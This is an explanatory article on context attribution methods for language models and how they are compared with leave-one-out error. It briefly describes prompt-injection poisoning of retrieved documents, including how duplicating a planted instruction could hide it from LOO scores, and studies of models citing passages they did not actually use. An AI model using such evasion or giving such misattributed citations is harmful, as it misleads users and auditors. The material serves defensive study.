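# Context attribution methods and how closely they match the leave-one-out error

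## What context attribution asks of a language model

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to produce a particular response. The input usually consists of a query, such as a user's question, and a context, which is the text the model should draw on in answering. The context might be a news article, a set of search results or the earlier turns of a conversation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *ContextCite* and gave it the definition that later papers have largely kept.

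Much of the interest in context attribution comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and places them in the model's context before the model answers. If the system retrieves twenty pages, a reader cannot tell from the answer which of them influenced it, or whether any did. Knowing this would help people credit the right source, cut useless text from the context, and catch poisoning attacks, in which an outsider hides an instruction in a document to steer the model's output. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and applied their own method, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

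### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may take several. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and every later step is arithmetic on such lists. Attribution methods that rely on calculus need a quantity that can change by a tiny amount, so they can use embeddings but not tokens, which are either present or absent.

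The arithmetic ends in a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, as a candidate for the next position. An autoregressive model, the kind at issue here, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response R, given context C and query Q, is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, including the part of the response that already exists. A product of several hundred numbers below 1 is too small to be convenient, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

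$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

If a hypothetical response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its natural log-probability is about −1.02. If an edit to the context lowers the first token's probability to 0.05 and leaves the other two unchanged, the log-probability falls by about 2.3 to −3.32, which means the response has become ten times less likely. Context attribution uses differences like this one.

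The response stays fixed in this calculation, and the model only scores it under the altered context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes this scoring step as a deterministic measurement function that runs the model and returns one number. Fixing the response removes the noise of fresh sampling, but the drawback is that log-probability depends on wording as well as meaning.

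In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) raised a version of this worry about tracing outputs to training data. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changed the answer to 3,475,000 meters, the original string might become much less likely even though the claim is the same. They proposed comparing the meaning of the two outputs instead. Work on context attribution has mostly kept using probabilities, which take less computation and vary smoothly. A high score can therefore reflect a source's influence on phrasing alone.

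### Sources and their scores

Before scoring can start, someone has to divide the context into pieces, called sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow a source to be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, but they mostly use sentences, because standard software can split text into sentences automatically. Retrieved documents and worked examples in a prompt already have clear boundaries. For other text, the person who sets up the task must choose the boundaries. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains two questions about the Moon, followed by a request to explain things as if to a five-year-old. They treat the two questions as one source and the request as another.

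Smaller sources locate an influence more precisely, but there are more of them to score. One example in *ContextCite*, a question about the weather in Antarctica, has a context of 98 sentences. Deleting a very small source, such as a single word, may also leave a sentence ungrammatical in a way that was rare in the model's training data. Liaw and colleagues nonetheless use single tokens as sources, and note that their technique extends to any other way of dividing the context.

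With the sources fixed, a context attribution method is a function that takes the sources $s_1, \ldots, s_d$ and returns $d$ real numbers, one score for each source. A higher score should mean that the source mattered more to the response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses almost the same definition. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) adds the model and the response as explicit arguments, because it uses a small model to score the sources for a response that a large model wrote. The definition then has to specify the target model, which is the model whose behaviour the scores should explain.

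The definition also covers part of a response. To attribute a single sentence, one replaces the probability of the whole response with the probability of that sentence given the context, the query and the response so far. This is often more useful for long answers, since different sentences may depend on different sources.

None of this settles what it means for a source to matter. A function that returned random numbers would satisfy the definition.

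### Causing a claim and supporting it

Suppose a context contains the sentence "The trial enrolled 200 patients, of whom 40 completed it," and the model answers that the trial enrolled 40 patients. The model has misread the sentence, which contradicts the claim but also caused it, since the model would have been unlikely to produce that number without it. A search for the claim's cause would find this sentence, which a person needs to see to correct the mistake, whereas a search for support would find nothing.

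Worledge and colleagues distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. Corroborative attribution requires only comparing two texts to see whether the source contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it, or entails it. The same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it. Contributive attribution always concerns a particular model. Worledge and colleagues defined it formally for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. They suggested in an appendix that the same idea could apply to a prompt, by considering what the output would be if the source were not in the context. Context attribution in the sense of Cohen-Wang and colleagues is contributive, and the most direct way to do it is to delete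 one source at a time and measure how far the response's log-probability falls.

A source can also support a claim without causing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One of the retrieved documents contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced it from what it learned in training and then cited a document that happened to agree. The output is identical in both cases. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization. It reserves the term "citation faithfulness" for citations where the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This condition is stricter than the one for contributive attribution, and the misread sentence about the trial would fail it.

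The citations that a chatbot writes into its own answer cannot stand in for context attribution. Developers prompt or train models to cite passages that support a claim, and evaluators usually check the citations with natural language inference software, which estimates whether one text entails another. This procedure selects for passages that support the claim, but the citation is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation that produced the claim.

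Several experiments suggest that the passage a model cites can differ from the one it used to produce its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model with 7 billion parameters answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that claim, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the edited passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three datasets drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one drawn from the web. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with an earlier version of this test, but they used a different and much larger model and counted only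 cases where the planted words reappeared in the new answer. None of these figures is a general rate, and the test is indirect, because a citation that moved after the edit may have been correct before it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the cause more directly. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have learned it in training. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, close to the share for claims that did come from the passages. Inference software did no better than chance at separating the two groups. The exact rates deserve little weight, because one model's rate ranged from 4.6% to 16.3%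 depending on how far the researchers shifted the date.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible mechanism. They copied internal values between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant one, to see which values controlled the decision to cite. That decision leaned heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and in the question. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors, so the citation may come from a process that runs alongside the answer. This is one model on short, single-fact questions, and it would be rash to assume that larger systems work the same way.

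### Attention weights and gradients

If the contributive question is about what happens inside a model, it makes sense to look there for an answer. Most attempts have used one of two internal quantities.

An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the token that the model is currently processing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, and a transformer stacks many layers with many heads in each. For the current token the head computes a list of numbers that researchers call a query (no relation to the user's query). For each token that it can draw on, it computes two further lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a raw score, then scales the scores and passes them through a function called softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the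 total. The results are positive and add up to 1: scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, with $d_k$ the length of a key,

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention weight gives the proportion of a token's value in a mixture. It does not show what that value contained or what later layers did with it, so a large weight does not prove that the model relied on the token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that scores built from attention do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

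The other quantity is the gradient. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed, and a gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all the inputs. For context attribution, the output is usually the log-probability of the response, and the inputs are the numbers in the context's embeddings, so every token gets a list of derivatives as long as its embedding. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them together, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once. This is much less than rerunning the model for every source would take. However, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and deleting a sentence is a much larger change, so the gradient is a poor guide to its effect.

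### Where the methods come from

Gradient methods score a source by how sensitive the response's probability or log-probability is to small changes in the source's embeddings. Attention methods score it by the weight that attention heads give to its tokens. Perturbation methods remove or alter sources, rerun the model and derive scores from the change in the response's probability.

This grouping is older than the name "context attribution". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) used the same families to group methods for ranking input tokens, and Liu and colleagues describe context attribution as a special case of feature attribution, the general study of how a model's predictions depend on its inputs. Feature attribution methods were often first applied to classifiers, which assign one label to an input. According to *Jacobian Scopes*, gradient methods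 were first developed systematically for image classifiers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists LIME and SHAP among the perturbation methods. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Some of the early attention work that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite used attention weights to visualize machine translation.

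These methods fit generated text imperfectly because a classifier makes one prediction, whereas a response is a long series of predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) objects to the common workaround of applying a method designed for classifiers at every generation step and adding up the direct influence of the prompt. That sum leaves out any influence that passes through text the model has already generated. For example, a context might give a price of 12 and a quantity of 5, and the model might first write "12 × 5 = 60" and then "The total is 60." The model can copy the 60 in the second sentence from the first, so the context's direct effect on the second sentence may be close to zero, even though the price and quantity both came from the context. Deleting the price from the context would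 also miss this influence if the first sentence of the response stayed in place.

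## The leave-one-out error as a reference

Deleting a source $s_i$ and scoring the same response again gives the leave-one-out (LOO) error of that source. It is the log-probability of the response with the full context, minus its log-probability when only $s_i$ is missing:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

The leave-one-out error measures a source's effect on how likely the response is, not a mistake, despite its name. A positive score means that the source made the response more likely. A score of 0.69, for instance, means that the response becomes half as likely without the source. A negative score means that the response becomes more likely without the source, which can happen when the source contradicts what the model wrote. The sign convention varies. Liaw and colleagues subtract in the other order when they plot their results, so their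 most influential passage has the lowest value.

Scoring every source takes one extra forward pass (a single run of the model over a text) per source, since the model already computes the probabilities for the full context while it writes the response. Each extra pass covers nearly the whole context, so doubling the context's length doubles both the number of passes and the length of each, and the total computation grows about fourfold. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, in which the average context has 166 sentences and the longest has 872. Liu and colleagues, whose AttriBoT system approximates LOO scores with much less computation, needed exact scores for comparison. To keep the computation manageable, they left out scientific papers with 60 or more paragraphs and cut some Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs. Their contexts average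 between about 1,200 and 4,100 tokens, which is short by current standards.

### From erasing words to deleting sources

The method goes back to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), in which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky studied small networks that classified words or sentences, for example by rating how favourable a sentence from a film review was. They erased one part of the input, such as a word or a single number in a word's vector, and recorded how the log-probability of the correct label changed.

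Their score was a relative change, which means that they divided the difference by the original log-probability. This inflates the score wherever the model was already confident. If erasing a word lowers the label's probability from 0.99 to 0.35, the relative change is about 103. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.18, the relative change is about 1.5, although the label becomes nearly three times less likely in both cases. The plain difference that researchers use now is about 1 in both. (The formula in the paper also has the wrong sign for the scores it accompanies. It can never exceed 1, while the word "masterpiece" scores 104.)

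Li and colleagues scored words by their effect on the correct label, whereas context attribution scores sources by their effect on whatever the model wrote. A negative score in their work therefore marked a word that had misled the model. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped their network to recognise strong praise. In context attribution the response may be wrong, so a source with a negative score may be the accurate one.

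LOO is a good reference partly because it is an intervention. The experimenter removes one source and leaves everything else unchanged, so any difference in the output is an effect of the removal, whereas an attention weight is read from a run in which nothing was changed. LOO also depends only on the model's inputs and output probabilities, so nobody has to decide which layers or attention heads count. It can therefore serve as a common standard for methods that examine different parts of a model.

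No method can beat LOO at finding the single most influential source, because LOO removes each source in turn and measures which removal lowers the probability of the response most. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this purpose. LOO is not guaranteed to find the most influential pair or larger group of sources.

### Redundancy and joint need

Suppose that a user asks when a museum will reopen. The context has three sources. Two are news reports, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which both give the date. The third, $s_3$, is a leaflet with the museum's full name, which the response repeats. Suppose also that the log-probability of the response follows a simple rule, in which a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise:

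$$\log p = -6 + 4\,[s_1 \text{ or } s_2 \text{ is present}] + 1.5\,[s_3 \text{ is present}]$$

| Sources removed | Log-probability | Fall from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| $s_3$ | −2 | 1.5 |
| $s_1$ and $s_2$ | −4.5 | 4 |
| All three | −6 | 5.5 |

The LOO scores are 0 for each report and 1.5 for the leaflet. All three are correct, and the reports score 0 because removing either one has no effect while the other remains. But removing both would make the response about 55 times less likely, so the zeros do not mean that both reports are useless. The leaflet also ranks first, although it does not contain the date the user asked for.

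Li and colleagues found a similar problem in word vectors. One of the 50 numbers in each vector dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another number became dominant, and removing both did not lower accuracy. Retraining lets a network learn a substitute, while deleting part of a prompt does not, but in both cases a part can look unnecessary because something else carries the same information.

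Retrieval makes this common, since a good search often returns several pages with the same fact. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing LOO scores or any approximation to them. In the example, removing $s_2$ first would raise the score of $s_1$ from 0 to 4. Removing duplicates is easy when two passages match word for word, but harder when two journalists report the same date in different words. It also changes the context, so the scores no longer describe the prompt that the model answered, and whichever report is removed receives no score. An alternative is to keep both reports and treat them as one source, which scores 4 and leaves the context unchanged.

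The opposite case arises when the model needs two sources together. One question that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used concerns an artist who has worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. One sentence in the context lists King Crimson among the acts that Steven Wilson has worked with, and another gives the release date of his album. If the model can settle on Wilson only by combining them, the "or" in the rule above becomes an "and":

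$$\log p = -6 + 4\,[s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ are present}] + 1.5\,[s_3 \text{ is present}]$$

Removing either $s_1$ or $s_2$ now causes the full drop of 4, so each gets a score of 4. The three scores add up to 9.5, but removing everything causes a drop of only 5.5, so LOO scores are not shares of a total.

How often this matters depends on how independently real sources act. In *ContextCite*'s Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Liu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they compared each paragraph's score with the sum of its sentences' scores and found a correlation of 0.97.

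This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Most paragraphs have little effect on the answer, so a few large values can dominate the correlation. The correlation would also stay high if every sum were twice as large as it should be. Above all, the test compares sentences within a paragraph, where a writer has little reason to give the same fact twice, while duplicates in retrieved text are usually in different documents.

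### Choices inside the definition

The formula does not specify how to remove a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete its tokens and join what remains, and they mention a placeholder as an alternative. Deletion usually leaves ordinary text, but if the next sentence begins with "He also", it may no longer be clear who "he" is.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. A string of these tokens in the middle of a prompt is unusual, so part of the change in probability may come from the odd input and not from the missing information. ReAGent, a method in the same comparison, uses a second language model to fill the gap with plausible words. This avoids strange inputs, but the score then measures the effect of swapping one text for another.

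Liaw and colleagues leave the tokens where they are and block attention to them. Every attention head in every layer multiplies each token's contribution by a survival weight $\chi_j$, which is 1 for a token that stays and 0 for a token that goes. If $a_{tj}$ is the scaled raw score that links the current token $t$ to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, the head's output becomes

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}} \, v_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}}}$$

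The survival weight also appears in the denominator, so the remaining attention weights still add up to 1. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first token leaves 0.73 and 0.27 for the other two. The mask must cover every layer, or neighbouring tokens could absorb the masked token's content in one layer and pass it on in the next.

All other operations in a transformer act on each position separately. The result is therefore the same as running the model on the prompt without the token, except that every other token keeps its old position. Ordinary deletion moves later text to earlier positions, by one for a single token but possibly by hundreds for a long document. Since transformers use positions, the two definitions can give the same source different scores, and a comparison between methods should use one of them throughout.

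Masking is also useful for theory because $\chi_j$ can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes removal gradual and allows the use of calculus. Liaw and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to define partial removal, but their version at least ends at a well-defined deletion when the weight reaches 0.

The size of the sources affects the LOO scores as well as the amount of computation. If the two reports about the museum formed a single document and the sources were documents, no other source would repeat the information, and the document would score 4. If the sources were sentences, both reports would score 0 again. Only repetition between sources causes this problem, so larger sources make it less likely, but they also show less precisely where the information came from.

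Finally, the score can measure a source's effect on the whole response or on one statement in it. Because log-probabilities add up, a source's score for the whole response is the sum of its scores for the individual statements, so opposite effects can cancel. A source that raises the log-probability of one statement by 2 and lowers that of another by 2 scores 0 for the whole response.

### What a fixed response conceals

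Scoring a single statement brings back the problem in the price and quantity example, where the model could copy the total from a sentence it had already written. The same can happen within a name, since a model given the first half of "Schwarzenegger" hardly needs a source to complete it.

In causal inference terms, LOO for a single statement measures a source's direct effect, because it holds the earlier part of the response fixed and so excludes any influence the source has through that earlier text. The total effect would also include how the earlier text would change if the model rewrote the response without the source. Scoring the whole response reduces the problem, because the sum then includes the sentence where the information first appears, but it does not help someone who wants to know where the final line of a long piece of reasoning came from.

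In December 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposed a way to restore the indirect influence, under the name CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE starts from any existing attribution method, which need not be LOO. For each sentence of the response, that method scores all the earlier sentences, including those in the response itself. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total, so that the weights leading into each response sentence add up to 1. This gives a graph with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones. To find the influence of a prompt sentence on a chosen response sentence, one multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the paths. If the matrix $A$ holds the weights, the total influence is

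$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many non-zero terms because arrows only run forward in the text.

In the price example, the last sentence, "The total is 60", might draw 0.9 of its weight from the earlier sentence "12 × 5 = 60" and 0.1 from the user's question. The earlier sentence might draw half of its weight from the price and half from the quantity. Counting only direct influence gives the question all the credit for the last sentence. When influence that passes through the earlier sentence is included, the price and the quantity get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 each, and the question gets 0.1.

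The paper tested each ranking by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and tracking the probability of the original output. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, which leaves a smaller area under the probability curve. The comparison covered five underlying methods, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and two versions of the area measure. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in all 120 combinations, by 11% to 16% on average.

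The gains were uneven. With the method that replaces one sentence at a time, which is the closest to LOO, the area for one model on a multi-step question-answering dataset fell from 0.305 to 0.230. With another method on the simpler task of repeating facts from the prompt, it fell from 0.185 to 0.184. The paper's larger headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a separate test on mathematics problems, which rewards a method for spreading its scores evenly over the relevant sentences.

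These results make it likely that indirect influence matters in multi-step responses. However, CAGE's scores are shares, so they no longer measure how far the probability would fall. The weights into a response sentence add up to 1 even if the model wrote that sentence from memory and no source had much effect on it, whereas LOO scores would all be close to zero. CAGE also inherits the errors of the attribution method it builds on. Applied to the LOO scores of 0, 0 and 1.5 for the museum, it would give the leaflet all the credit.

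The normalization that causes some of this seems to help when the underlying method removes sentences. In a smaller test with 100 inputs, it reduced the area from 0.214 with raw scores to 0.186. But for a method that combines attention with gradients, skipping the division was slightly better (0.346 against 0.351), so the paper's claim that relaxing its constraints consistently hurts is too strong.

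### Is it the right notion of importance?

The best argument for LOO is that it measures exactly what changes when one document is removed and all the others stay in place. Someone who wants to drop a document to save space needs to know this. For them, a score of 0 for $s_1$ is correct, and a high score would be misleading. Anyone who can obtain the model's probabilities can check the score by repeating the deletion.

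The same zero is a failure for other purposes. If publishers deserve credit when a model uses their reporting, it seems wrong for two publishers to receive none because both supplied the date and either one would have been enough. The problem is worse for security, because an attacker who plants the same instruction in two documents could bring both scores close to zero while still controlling the response.

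Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie SHAP, would avoid this. A source's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the sources could be put into the context. In the museum example, $s_1$ adds 4 if it comes before $s_2$ and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 2. The three scores are 2, 2 and 1.5, which add up to the total effect of 5.5. Computing these values exactly may require a run for every subset of the sources, which is over a million runs for 20 sources.

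Shapley values also fail to distinguish redundant sources from sources that the model needs together. If the model needs $s_1$ and $s_2$ together, each again adds 4 in half of the orders, so the scores are still 2, 2 and 1.5. Linear surrogate models fitted to uniformly random ablations have the same limitation. LOO gives $s_1$ and $s_2$ scores of 0 each if they are redundant and 4 each if the model needs both. This difference matters when deciding what to delete, because removing one of them is harmless in the first case and ruins the response in the second.

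Li and colleagues had already tried another way to deal with groups. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's decision. In the museum example, a similar search could look for the smallest set of sources whose removal causes a large fall in probability, and it could return the two reports as a pair. However, it would give a set rather than a score for every source, and the search takes a lot of computation.

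LOO is therefore a sound standard for judging approximations to LOO, but a method that agrees with it may still miss something that mattered. A method that gave both news reports high scores would agree poorly with LOO, even though it would have found the two places where the model could have read the date.

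## How agreement with the leave-one-out error is measured

Researchers can use several measures of how well a method's scores match those from an exact LOO run on the same 40 sentences, and the choice of measure can decide which method looks best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score the inputs to a model, describes earlier work in which popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with each other, and the best method by one measure was often the worst by another.

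Some measures compare a method's scores with LOO scores, while others compare them with the effects of removing several sources together. LOO itself can do badly on the second kind.

### Correlation

The most familiar comparison is the Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ are the LOO scores, $b_i$ are the method's scores, and a bar marks a mean,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

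Pearson correlation lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 whenever the method's scores, plotted against the leave-one-out errors, fall on a rising straight line, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large can still have a correlation of 1. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores and errors instead of their values.

Pearson correlation and rank correlation with LOO can differ widely for the same method. Suppose that five sources have LOO scores of 5, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and that a method gives them 5, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The method has found the only source that matters, and its Pearson correlation with LOO is above 0.999. Its rank correlation is 0 because it reversed the order of the other four sources. Most sources in a long context hardly matter, so a rank correlation over all sources mostly measures agreement on the order of very small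 scores.

### Outliers and average precision

Liu and colleagues use Pearson correlation to check some of their assumptions, but their main measure is mean average precision (mAP). They reason that only a few sources strongly influence a typical answer or summary, so a good approximation should rank those few highest. They use a statistical test for outliers, the generalized extreme studentized deviate test, to decide which LOO scores are large enough to count.

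The test starts with the largest LOO score in a context and calculates how many standard deviations it lies above the mean. With $N$ scores $Y_1, \ldots, Y_N$, mean $\bar Y$ and standard deviation $s$, it compares

$$G = \frac{\max_i Y_i - \bar Y}{s} \qquad \text{with} \qquad G_{\text{crit}} = \frac{(N-1)\,t}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{N-2+t^2}}$$

Here $t$ is the value that a t-distribution with $N-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2N)$, and the significance level $\alpha$ is 0.05. If $G$ is larger than $G_{\text{crit}}$, the source is an outlier. In a context with 40 sources, this means the largest score has to lie more than about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. After finding an outlier, the test removes its score and repeats the calculation on the rest, until it finds no further outlier or has found 50. It can rarely reach that limit, since the contexts in the three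 datasets average between 38 and 50 sources.

An outlier in this sense stands out from the other sources in its context, but isn't necessarily important in absolute terms. If a model answers from memory and every LOO score is close to zero, a source with a score of 0.05 may still count as an outlier.

Several large scores can also keep one another from being detected, because together they raise the standard deviation. If four of 40 sources score 3 each and the rest score 0, the first value of $G$ is 2.96, just under the threshold. A procedure that stops there finds no outliers, although four sources clearly stand out. The test that Bernard Rosner published in 1983 avoids this by continuing past values below the threshold and counting every score up to the last one that exceeds it as an outlier. Liu and colleagues describe the version that stops. If their software works as they describe,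 it will find no outliers for some responses that depend on several sources.

Average precision then measures how high the method ranks the outliers. For each outlier, one takes the sources ranked up to and including it and computes the fraction that are outliers. Average precision is the mean of these fractions. If there are two outliers and the method ranks them first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Ranking them first and second would give 1. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all examples in a dataset. A random ranking of 40 sources with one outlier gets about 0.11 on average, so even a moderate mAP can be far better than chance.

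Average precision is undefined for an example with no outliers, because there is nothing to average. Liu and colleagues give no rule for this case. Suppose that a fifth of the examples have no outliers and a method averages 0.80 on the others. Its mAP is 0.80 if the examples with no outliers are skipped, 0.64 if they are counted as 0, and 0.84 if they are counted as 1. The order of the methods on one dataset would not change, because the target model's LOO scores alone determine which examples have no outliers. Comparisons between datasets or target models are less reliable, because the share of such examples can differ.

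mAP also leaves out a good deal by design. If two outliers have LOO scores of 8 and 2, a method may rank them in either order without penalty, and the sizes of its own scores never matter. The order of the non-outliers makes no difference either, as long as they stay below the outliers. Negative scores cannot be outliers, because the test only looks at the largest values, so a source that made the response much less likely counts the same as one with no effect. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know where an answer came from, but not for someone who is looking for a document that contradicts it.

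### Removing several sources together

The museum example shows how far the remaining measures can depart from LOO. The two news reports and the leaflet had LOO scores of 0, 0 and 1.5, and Shapley values of 2, 2 and 1.5. The correlation between these two lists is −1, the lowest possible, whether one uses values or ranks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the top-k drop for context attribution. It removes the $k$ sources that a method scores highest and records how far the log-probability of the response falls:

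$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{\text{top } k \text{ sources}\}, Q)$$

A larger drop is better. The drop is calculated separately for each sentence of the response, with $k$ equal to 1, 3 and 5, and then averaged. At $k = 1$ no method can beat LOO. In the museum example, LOO ranks the leaflet highest, and removing it gives a drop of 1.5, whereas the Shapley values rank one of the reports highest, and removing it gives 0. But at $k = 2$, removing the top two sources under LOO, the leaflet and one report, still gives only 1.5, while removing the top two under the Shapley values, both reports, gives 4. A large drop at $k = 3$ or $k = 5$ is therefore good evidence that a method finds influential groups of sources, but weak evidence that it agrees with LOO.

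Sarpong and Commey describe a complementary test, sufficiency, which keeps the top sources and removes everything else. In this test, a smaller fall in log-probability is better. The log-probability falls by 4 if only the leaflet remains, but by 1.5 if only one report remains.

A deletion curve, of which the tests of CAGE used a form, avoids having to choose $k$. It removes the sources one at a time in order of score, and a small area under the probability curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty context and adds the sources in the same order, so a large area is better. (In image classification, where these curves began, the starting point is often a blurred picture.)

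The result can depend on whether the vertical axis shows probabilities or log-probabilities. The table gives the deletion curves for the museum, with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Log-probability after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area (log-probability) | Area (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO: leaflet, report, report | −0.5, −2, −2, −6 | −2.42 | 0.19 |
| Shapley: report, report, leaflet | −0.5, −0.5, −4.5, −6 | −2.75 | 0.31 |

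The Shapley ranking has the smaller area with log-probabilities, and the LOO ranking has the smaller area with probabilities. Removing the leaflet first cuts the probability from 0.61 to 0.14, so later removals can lower it by at most another 0.14. On the logarithmic scale, the larger drop comes when both reports are gone, which happens last under the LOO ranking.

In all these tests the method's own ranking decides which sources to remove. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted from work on training data, removes random sets of sources instead. Let $v$ be a list with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each source that goes. The prediction for $v$ is the sum of the scores of the sources that stay, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these predictions and the measured probabilities over $m$ random removals:

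$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(R \mid C_{v_j}, Q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the score of source $i$ and $C_{v_j}$ is the context that remains in the $j$-th removal.

Over all eight combinations of the museum's three sources, exact LOO scores get an LDS of 0.57 and the Shapley values get 0.81. The LOO scores do badly because they predict the same probability whenever the leaflet is present, even if both reports are removed. So a method can get a higher LDS than LOO while agreeing with LOO as little as possible.

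Real contexts are longer, which widens the gap between LDS and LOO. If each of 40 sources has a 50% chance of being kept, a random removal typically takes out about 20, whereas LOO takes out one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit ContextCite's scores to random removals, so LDS measures something close to what the method learns to predict. A high LDS means the scores predict the effects of random removals well, but it does not establish that they match LOO.

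LDS also depends on the values of the scores, not just their order. Adding 1 to every score leaves the order unchanged, so mAP and the top-k drop stay the same. But the LDS can change, because adding 1 to each score raises predictions more for contexts with more sources, regardless of what those sources contain. This can lower the LDS of gradient norms and attention weights, which give positive scores even to irrelevant text.

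Infidelity is the strictest of these measures, because it requires the scores to have the right size. Sarpong and Commey give a general definition for any change to a model's input. For the removal of sources, let $z_i$ be 1 if source $i$ goes and 0 if it stays, and let $\Delta(z)$ be the measured fall in the log-probability. Infidelity is the mean squared error of the predicted fall:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i z_i \tau_i - \Delta(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

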